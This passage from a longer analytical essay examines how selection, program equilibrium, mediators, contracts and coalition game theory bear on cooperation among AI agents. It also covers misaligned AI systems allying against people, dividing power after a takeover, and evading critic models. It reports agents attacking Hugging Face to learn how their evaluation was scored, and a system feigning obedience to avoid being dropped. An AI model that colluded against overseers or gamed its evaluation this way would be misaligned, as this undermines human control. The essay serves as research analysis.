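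Results from small models may not hold for stronger ones, which could cooperate more or less. Huynh and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride in public goods games, so more reasoning need not make agents more cooperative. The experiments that varied danger or rivalry used small, cheap or older models. Chen tested several of the strongest current models, but without a threat.

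## What selection and copying do to cooperation among AI systems

Companies and users keep the AI systems that work well for them and drop the others, so the mix of systems in use can change even if no single system learns anything. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more successors than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three. Developers build different systems for different uses, they base new versions on old ones or imitate their rivals, and customers adopt some systems far more than others.

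### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition to favour such systems for several reasons:

1. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI will outperform those that don't, so people will supervise less and less.
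2. Systems with weaker restrictions have more options. A system told only to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding system can, and can also break the law when nobody would notice.
3. A system that a business cannot do without will last longer than one that is easy to switch off.
4. AI systems may come to design their own successors, with new generations appearing far faster than those of any animal.

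Hendrycks also doubts that the mechanisms behind human cooperation would make AI systems help people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return, and AI systems are not our relatives. A group of AI systems that includes people will lose to one that doesn't, unless the people add something. But the same mechanisms could lead AI systems to help each other, so he expects them to cooperate among themselves and compete with us.

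The prediction that AI systems will side with each other is less well supported than the prediction that they will be selfish. In Hendrycks's account, the competitors are companies and states, each with its own people and AI systems. A company whose AI systems did favours for a rival's AI systems would lose business. As long as people contribute something, this competition should favour systems loyal to their own company. If people stopped contributing, AI systems could still form several rival groups instead of one united group.

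### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as natural selection in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Engineers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and make large changes at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within a line of descent.

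An AI system could pretend to be obedient so that developers keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with this motive would already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain how selfishness began. They do not claim that bred systems are safe, since an army could breed them for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature.

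The disagreement is therefore largely about how close AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions when the harm could be irreversible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system becomes able to evolve.

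Even when people set the rules, selection can change traits that nobody meant to change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by a new one with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents did not know about the payments.

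| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for mistakes** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge for text** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for text, a typical agent at first lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. The survivors had instructions to answer silently and quickly. Agents need text to work through a problem, so their accuracy collapsed along with the length of their answers. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, replacing agents at random, which shows that rewording alone did not cause the collapse.

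This is a problem for the comparison with breeding, because the people who designed the market controlled only what they measured. Companies that select AI agents for profit or low cost could make them less cooperative without intending to. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because its agents never dealt with each other.

### When copies count as relatives

Copies of one AI model count as perfect relatives under Hamilton's rule only in certain conditions. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the trait that makes the helper help. (Hendrycks prints Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, though his argument does not depend on it.)

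Suppose 20% of the agents in a market are copies of a model that always helps its partner, and 60% of the partners these copies meet are also copies. Relatedness is then

(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

so helping spreads if it brings more than twice what it costs. If the copies met partners at random, only 20% of their partners would be copies, and relatedness would be zero. Their help would benefit rival models as often as chance allows, however alike the copies were.

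Copies could avoid this by recognising each other and helping nobody else. All their help would then go to other helpers, so helping would spread whenever it benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. But a selfish individual may grow the beard too. A rival's agent could likewise claim to be a copy, so the copies would need a reliable way to check.

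The copies may also work for different principals, the people or companies they act for. One copy might negotiate for a seller and another for a buyer, and the seller's agent might give up €1 to bring the buyer €3. The model's users would gain €2 between them, so the model could spread if people choose models by their average results. But the seller would lose money, and he could tell his agent to put his interests first. Other users could copy this instruction whichever model they use. If two copies of a model are no more likely than other agents to have the same instruction, they are unrelated with respect to the instruction, which now determines their behaviour.

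Hamilton's rule applies to whatever gets copied, which may be the model, an instruction or a company's way of using AI. It predicts that copies will help each other if the tendency to help is part of what gets copied, the help goes mostly to others with the same tendency, and the recipient's gain leads to more copying. When one principal owns both copies and wants the highest total payoff, they face no cooperation dilemma.

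### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as text before choosing a move. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players submit this program:

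*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without a second round, a punisher or an outside threat. The players may be strangers with different goals, since the program checks only the text.

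Requiring identical text makes the program fragile, because an extra space would lead two equally cooperative programs to defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and makes the same move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates outright and all the rest follow. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2, so its owner would do better to submit a cooperative program.

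A language model is much harder to read because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret and that its developer usually keeps secret. An agent could show another agent its written instructions, but the other would need proof that they are genuine and that the model will follow them. Program equilibrium is more practical for simple agents that run on published code, or when a trusted third party runs both programs.

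### Mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more practical arrangements on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas with two or three players. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. In a single round with no such arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

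The researchers then added arrangements that can sustain cooperation among selfish players. One was repetition with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round. Another was reputation, in which partners changed every round but could see each other's recent record. In the other two, the agents first proposed and voted on a rule:

- A mediator plays for anyone who hands over the decision, and everyone knows in advance what it will do. It might cooperate if both players use it and defect for a player who uses it alone. This works like Tennenholtz's program, but the players only need to trust the mediator.
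- A contract commits players to pay each other depending on what they do. If anyone who defects against a cooperator owes him 1.5 points, the defector ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of nothing. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other does.

The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after selection, which Tewolde and colleagues simulated by letting models that earned more become more common.

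| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round, no arrangement** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation** | 32% | not tested |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners' records** | 23% | not tested |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

No rival or hazard threatened these agents, so the results count against the view that cooperation among AI agents needs an external threat, and support the view that repeated dealings can be enough, though much less so when partners keep changing. The models used reputation poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and more information made the results worse. In 58% of the decisions where they had reputation information, the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions.

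Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the result assumes a high enough chance of further rounds. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, as with the folk theorem. The experiments suggest that the models reach cooperation more easily when a rule spells it out in advance.

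Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. In the equal mix, one version of Gemini 3 Flash received 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, received 56%. Unlike repetition, contracts and mediators need an enforcer. The experiment's software filled that role, but AI agents dealing with each other outside any legal system would have no one to fill it.

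### Imitation in large groups

Selection had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. In half of the requests they asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a selfish one. Each model then turned its strategies into computer programs. During the games, the programs saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, though they could have been set up to read each other, as Tennenholtz's do.

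Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After each set of games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and tended to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying, with earnings scaled from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

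| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Collective-risk game** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, at least half of the group has to contribute to prevent a disaster. Large groups did badly despite this shared danger, partly because the collective strategies contributed more than necessary. Selfish players could therefore hold back without causing the disaster, and others copied them.

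Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better. By chance, some groups of four contain only collective players, and these groups earn a lot. But in a single round of their public goods game, chance differences between groups would not be enough to favor contributing. Contributions are doubled, so a player in a group of four gets back only half of what they give and always loses by contributing. The strategies must therefore gain from responding to each other over the 20 rounds.

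A simple example shows how much group size can matter. Suppose some players contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else contributed in the round before, while the rest never contribute. In a group made up entirely of conditional players, each earns 2 a round, or 40 in total. A player who defects in a group of four with three conditional players gets 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 21.5. In any other group of four, a conditional player ends up 0.5 behind what he would have earned by never contributing. If *x* is the share of conditional players in the population, the chance that all three partners are conditional is *x*³, and conditional players spread if

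18.5 × *x*³ > 0.5 × (1 − *x*³)

This is true once *x* is above about 30%. In a group of 64, all 63 partners would have to be conditional, so the same calculation gives a threshold of about 95%. More forgiving strategies could survive a few defectors, but they would give players a reason to defect. The real programs were more varied, so the example explains the direction of the result better than its size.

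### Why selection helps in one setting and hurts in another

Selection favours whatever earns more than the alternatives. In Tewolde and colleagues' games with a mediator, other players usually defect against a model that does not use the mediator, so that model earns less and selection removes it. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, a defector saves its contribution and is hard to identify, so selection favours it. Both studies used repeated games, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. Players in Tewolde and colleagues' games could respond to one or two known partners, while a player in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 could respond only to a total.

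Cooperation also depends on which agents compare earnings with one another. In the collective-risk games with language models, an agent that harmed its own group could win only if the other agents had no better-performing group to copy.

The outcome also depends on which strategies are available to copy. In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents decide how much to give to changing partners, with each gift doubling in value. The half that earned the most survived to the next generation and passed on advice to newcomers. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation rose over ten generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. Each new agent wrote its own strategy after receiving the advice, so some of the change could have come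 from how the model tends to rewrite strategies rather than from selection. The experiment had no version without selection to separate the two effects.

Selection restores cooperation in these simulations, but it might not preserve it. Tewolde and colleagues changed only the proportions of six existing models, whereas developers keep introducing new ones. A population of AI agents that had met no defectors for a long time could lose its ability to retaliate, as in the cycles described earlier. A mediator with a fixed public rule might be less vulnerable, because its readiness to defect does not depend on the players' habits.

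### Norms and punishment among agents

Vallinder and Hughes also let agents give up some of their own resources to take resources away from a partner. This raised earnings among the Claude agents but not among the others. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported similar differences between models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where agents in a public goods game could join a group that allowed members to reward and punish each other. Some models kept cooperation high, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before acting, did poorly. The ability to punish is evidently not enough to sustain cooperation if agents use it badly or don't use it at all.

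A language-model agent might punish free riders because it imitates angry people or follows an instruction, but an agent told to maximise its own points has no reason to fine someone it will never meet again. A contract that automatically imposes payments avoids this problem because, once the agents have accepted it, nobody has to decide to punish.

Chen studied how AI agents respond when their own group mistreats them and they can leave at a cost. Of the four ways Chen tried to repair the relationship, a signal from the group about its norms worked, but an apology from the offenders did not. In another test, agents did not leave uninvited for a richer group even when moving was free, though many agents using weaker models left when the richer group invited them. If other agents are as reluctant to leave, the risk of losing members will give badly run groups little reason to improve, and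 successful groups will attract few newcomers.

### What good rules cannot fix

Some losses remain even with a well-designed contract and perfect enforcement. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for trade in 1983. Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer's agent each know what an item is worth to their own client, but not what it is worth to the other. Both values lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If trade is voluntary and nobody subsidises it, no set of rules can ensure that selfish agents trade every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

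Under one common rule, the buyer's and seller's agents each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A selfish buyer's agent names a price below its true value to get a better deal, and a seller's agent usually names one above its own. In the standard equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and they achieve 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule does better in this case.

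Agents that care about each other's results can reduce the loss. Let each agent count a gain to the other side as worth *w* times a gain to its own. Solving for the same kind of equilibrium, the smallest difference in value at which they trade is

(1 − *w*) / (4 + 2*w*)

| Weight on the other side's gain | Smallest difference at which they trade | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 84% |
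| 0.25 | 0.17 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Agents that value the other side's gain as much as their own have no reason to exaggerate, because the price only moves money between them. Giving that gain half as much weight still removes more than four fifths of the loss from exaggeration. Agents that could read each other's stored values could avoid the loss without caring about each other's gain, but a buyer would then have to reveal the most it is willing to pay.

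Selection could still work against agents that care about the other side. Such an agent gets its own principal a worse deal than a selfish agent would against the same opponent. Principals who choose agents only by results will tend to drop the considerate ones, unless considerate agents deal mainly with each other or developers agree to make all their agents considerate.

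## Whether a coalition of AI systems would outlast its opponent

Several AI systems with different goals might combine against people, or against other AI systems, and win. None of the experiments with language-model agents shows what the systems would do next, because no coalition in them defeated an opponent and then had to divide the winnings. Game theorists have studied this problem for political parties, juntas and allied states. Their models use only the members' strengths and aims, so they also apply to AI systems that pursue their aims fairly consistently.

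### Three members and one opponent

Suppose an opponent controls 12 units of computing power that three equally strong systems, A, B and C, want. Only all three together can beat the opponent. If A and B try to exclude C, C can withdraw and leave them with nothing, so the obvious agreement is an equal split of 4 units each. After the victory, though, any two of them can overpower the third, so A and B can take all 12 units and have 6 each.

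C can still bargain. It could offer A 7 units to change sides and keep 5 for itself, and B could then make a better offer. This could go on forever, because under any division some pair together has at most 8 of the 12 units and would gain by taking all 12. It ends if A and B shut C down, since C can then make no more offers. A promise of equal shares changes none of this unless something enforces it.

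The political scientist William Riker drew a general rule from such games in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* states the rule for rational, fully informed players who can pay each other and who gain only what others lose. They form coalitions just large enough to win, since any extra member would take a share without adding anything. Riker thought that people in real life make a coalition as large as they believe they need, so they end up with extra members if they overestimate the opponent. He also thought that a coalition breaks up once it has beaten everyone, and he saw the breakup of the alliance of 1941–45 as one example.

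In *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Robert Butterworth gave counterexamples to the principle and concluded that it does not hold in general. He could show only an upper limit on the number of players who gain, and that limit does not keep the winning coalition small.

For AI systems, the assumption that one member's gain is another's loss may be the bigger problem. If C's work adds 6 units to the 12, an equal split among three gives each member 6, so A and B gain nothing by expelling C. The same is true of any member that adds at least an equal share. But unlike human allies, A and B might be able to copy themselves and have the copies do C's work.

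### Fear of being next

A and B might also spare C because each fears being left alone with the other. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models this. In the model, any group with more than half of a coalition's total strength can permanently expel the rest, and members think ahead to who might be expelled next.

In a coalition of three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two can expel the third. But if 4 and 5 expel 3, then 5 has more than half of the remaining strength and can expel 4, so 4 has a reason to protect 3. The weaker member of any other pair would be in the same danger, so all three stay together, even without an enemy or any liking for each other. If all three are equally strong, neither member of a remaining pair can expel the other, so any two can safely expel the third. The table gives two more cases worked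 out from the same rule.

| Strengths | Share of strength needed to expel the rest | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3, 4, 5** | more than 50% | all three | in any pair, the stronger could expel the weaker |
| **4, 4, 4** | more than 50% | any two | neither of the two could expel the other |
| **3, 4, 5** | more than 60% | 4 and 5 | 5 has only 56% of the pair's strength |
| **3, 4, 8** | more than 50% | 8 alone | 8 is stronger than the other two together |

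The 60% rule makes expulsion harder, yet the weakest member loses its place, because the system with strength 4 no longer has to fear the one with strength 5. Exact equality is unlikely, and with strengths of 4, 4.01 and 4.02, the model again predicts that all three stay if more than half the strength is enough to win. In practice, a system with barely more than half the strength could hardly be sure of winning a fight, so two near-equals might well feel safe together.

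Strength can even be a disadvantage. If a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, the three weaker members have 12 of the 22 units of strength. They can expel the strongest and are then safe with each other. Something similar happened after Stalin died in 1953, when his successors arrested and executed Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. The rest did not stay together for long, however. Khrushchev forced out Malenkov and Molotov in 1957, though he let them live. The survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, treats the breakdown of a ruler's own coalition as a danger separate from protests and revolutions. It links such dangers to dictators' habit of choosing loyal people over competent ones for posts that require competence.

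### Why a member might refuse to join

The fourth member in that example could also be the opponent. Three systems with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can defeat an opponent with a strength of 10 and stay together afterwards. Three systems with a strength of 4 each can also defeat it, but then two of them can expel the third. A system that expects to be expelled should refuse to join, and the other two cannot win without it because their combined strength is only 8.

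If each of the three is equally likely to be the one expelled, a member in the 12-unit example has a two-thirds chance of getting 6 units, which is worth 4 on average. An opponent that can credibly offer one member 5 units to stay out will therefore prevent the coalition from forming. If a member is certain that the others will expel it, any offer is better than joining.

The members could also keep the coalition together by weakening the opponent without eliminating it, since they would still need each other.

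### Would rivals combine at all?

Some researchers hope to keep powerful AI systems in check by setting them against each other. If a system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, its goals probably conflict with those of other misaligned systems too. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) that they would combine against people anyway. He gives two familiar arguments first:

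- Very capable systems would come to reason in much the same way. Each could then predict what the others would decide and treat its own choice as a guide to theirs, without exchanging a word.
- They could inspect each other's code, as in program equilibrium, and build a successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own. People could not join this agreement, because they do not know how to write down their own values or check whether a system has them.

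Ruthenis thinks neither argument is necessary. He argues that rival oligarchs exploit the same population, and rival empires enslaved the same peoples, because the powerful talk to each other far more than to the weak. He imagines a tribe that offers to help one colonial power against another. That power meets its rival many times between its meetings with the tribe, and uses the tribe's offer to bargain. The rival makes a better offer, and the two divide the land.

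This does happen, but the weaker side sometimes does better than the tribe in the story. Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because it lay between British and French colonies. The colonial powers did not stay united. At Berlin in 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African land, and thirty years later they were fighting each other in Africa. Ruthenis's common-sense argument explains how systems with nothing in common could start an alliance. Only the successor would give them a reason to expect the alliance to last, and it depends on commitments they can verify.

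A reader replying to Ruthenis predicts that AI systems would form two coalitions. Systems that partly share human goals would unite around those goals, and the others would ally against them out of necessity, as the Axis powers did. The reader thinks the Axis powers would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler is more hopeful that people can prevent such alliances. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that secret cooperation is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse. Developers can reverse each of these conditions by having many different systems propose plans and others look for faults in them, limiting which systems can communicate with each other, and giving each system one task at a time. He repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting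 AI*, adding that such designs are attractive anyway because competition and criticism improve the answers.

If twenty AI critics each have a 10% chance of exposing a plot and decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is 12%. But twenty copies of one model might all expose the plot or all keep quiet, and different models trained on much the same text could also make similar choices. Critics of Drexler also argue that systems far cleverer than people would find some way to cooperate if they all gained from it. Two systems with different goals can still share an interest, since each would prefer an even chance of getting its way to the certainty that people shut both down. Drexler's supporters can answer that each might do even better by siding with people.

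Drexler's conditions also matter after a victory. Once nobody restricts the systems' communication, they can deal with each other freely and repeatedly, which should help them stay together. But if the coalition could have started without some of its members, it can also continue without them.

### Agents that choose their own groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether language-model agents settle into stable groups. They used six agents, two for each of the 2024 models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. For each of 200 questions, the agents could stay in their group, join another or work alone, with one agent moving per round. A grouping counted as stable if no agent would choose to move.

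When the researchers simply asked the agents what they preferred, 42% of attempts ended in a stable grouping. This rose to 58% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73% when they reasoned through a prompt covering each group's skills, its coordination costs and their own likely share. The agents had become more consistent. When asked to compare the same two groups again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time with the detailed prompt and 64% without any reasoning. If stability depends on five close decisions, the chance that all five come out the same way twice is 47% at the higher rate and 11% at the lower one. In one failed attempt, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group.

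So a coalition of AI systems could fall apart because its members are inconsistent, even if none of them betrays the others, though newer models may be steadier. But the result has a serious weakness, because every agent did best on its own. Guo and colleagues value a group by the best skills among its members, minus a penalty for coordination that rises with the group's size, and divide that value equally. By their formula, each of the six agents would earn at least 0.51 alone, while even two agents with perfect skills would earn only 0.32 each together. Since the researchers judged stability by what the agents said they preferred, a "stable" group may have been one whose members had not noticed this. The agents also had no opponent and could not expel each other.

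METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July, seemingly to understand how their evaluation was scored. All the agents came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about systems with different goals.

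### What people could offer

In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American and a Chinese AI system make a deal and design a joint successor, which kills most people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the scenario underestimates how well people could defend themselves with advanced technology of their own. In the online discussion of his reply, one participant asked why misaligned systems would make deals only with each other. He argued that a single faction could report the others to people in return for a reward. People could promise the reward in a contract that courts would uphold, whereas systems that plan to lie and break the law have little reason to trust each other's promises. He added that revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

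Another participant doubted that people would offer enough. People might also be unable to tell which faction was telling the truth once the systems were much cleverer than they were. The systems would not have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, as they would with strengths of 3, 4 and 5.

How much people would have to offer depends on what the system wants. A system that values every unit of resources equally would need a third of everything to give up a one-in-three chance of getting it all. A system whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources would accept a ninth. People could probably offer a modest system enough, but a very ambitious one might ask for more than they would ever agree to give.

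Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trading with people than from attacking them. Those who share this hope point out that human institutions already get people with opposed values to cooperate. Religious toleration followed Europe's wars of religion, and elections give losing parties a way back to power without a civil war. Such laws do not require shared goals, and they can replace verifiable promises because a third party enforces the agreement.

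Sceptics reply that powerful AI systems would influence the rules, as companies do through lobbying. Company owners at least share everyone else's need for breathable air, which AI systems do not have. If the systems could all gain by agreeing to take what people own, the law would protect people only while someone could enforce it against all the systems together.

A coalition that had overthrown human courts would also need new ones for its own disputes. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AI systems might build a government step by step, starting with joint strikes, then pooling money and voting, and eventually setting up a tax-funded police force. Such a government could protect C from A and B, but only if A and B could not take control of it.

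### When strengths change

Goldstein's main argument is that changes in power make bargains hard to keep. He starts from a standard model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both sides then prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. But bargaining can fail if they disagree about their chances. If one side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the other thinks its own chance is 60%, they expect 56% and 48% of the pot from war, and no division can satisfy both.

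A rival's growth can cause a war even if both sides agree on the odds and costs of fighting. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds, and war reduces its value to 0.8 from then on. A has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only 10% in the second round, because B is growing. If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 in each round, or 1.12 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.08 in the second, because B has no reason to offer more than A could expect from fighting. That totals 1.08, so A attacks even if B offers it everything in the first round. B could promise A a larger share later, but A has no reason to believe it.

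Goldstein applies this to people and AI systems. He expects AI to become more capable, perhaps suddenly, so people could not trust a deal made today, which is a problem for the contracts and rewards described above. He also points out that some deals would shift power, such as deals that let AI systems improve themselves or let people switch them off. He recommends limiting increases in capability and giving AI systems a part in democratic politics.

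The same difficulty would arise in a coalition of AI systems, whose members might improve at different speeds. The computing power they win would also make them stronger, so how they divide it determines who will be able to expel whom. If the members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the balance ends once the strongest grows past 7, because it can then expel both of the others. Before that, the two weaker members could join forces to expel it, but the one with strength 4 would then be able to expel the one with strength 3. The weakest member loses either way, so it has no particular reason to help. Fear of being next can therefore hold a coalition together only while its members' relative strengths stay roughly the same.

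### Binding promises and shared goals

The members could avoid much of this by committing themselves while they still need each other. If A, B and C hand their weapons and computing power to a joint successor before they defeat the opponent, A and B will have no means to expel C. Each would have to check that the successor serves all three and that nobody can take it back. Ruthenis admits that any member might try to tilt the successor towards its own goals while they are building it. He expects them to succeed anyway, since people manage to keep some treaties, and thinks cryptography might help. They would also have to finish before the opponent noticed, and any member that could still rewrite itself would need to bind its future versions too. If they succeeded, they would no longer need an enemy to stay together, but they would hardly be separate systems any more.

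Partly shared goals can help without any such machinery. Let each of three equal members count a unit that another member holds as worth *w* units of its own. If they split the 12 units equally, each values the result at 4 + 8*w*. If two expel the third at no cost, each of the two values the result at 6 + 6*w*. They prefer to expel the third unless *w* is at least 1, so even a strong concern for each other does not protect it. But suppose the fight destroys a fifth of the pot. Each of the two then has 4.8 units and values the result at 4.8 + 4.8*w*. Staying together is at least as good if

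4 + 8*w* ≥ 4.8 + 4.8*w*, or *w* ≥ ¼

If the fight would destroy a third of the pot or more, even completely selfish members gain nothing by it.

Shared goals would also weaken Goldstein's argument, since a member has less to fear from a rival that will use its new strength for much the same ends. Whether copies of one model share goals in this way depends on what they want. Copies that all want the same state of the world have nothing to fight over. But if each copy wants computing power for itself, they are rivals like any others, and because they are equally strong, two of them could safely expel a third.

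## Whether the developers and states behind AI would keep cooperating

American AI companies might cooperate because they fear China, and the United States and China might cooperate because both fear AI. Companies and states can also punish one another, for example through courts or trade restrictions, and they expect to keep dealing with each other for years. For them, cooperating mostly means taking more time over safety. They would all gain if everyone did this, but one that slows down alone may lose its market or its military advantage to a rival.

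### A race in which caution costs the lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

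Suppose there are two developers with an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both have a safety level of 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.25. Cutting further to 0.4 would lower a developer's expected payoff to 0.24, so the danger stops them there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

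In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of

maximum capability / (*e* × number of teams)

or full safety if this is above 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead at an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when the maximum capability is 1.

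| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two developers, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two developers, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five developers, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **Five developers, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lower when skill matters more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 2, two developers who know neither their own capability nor each other's would take full safety precautions even at an enmity of 1.

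### When safe conduct spreads

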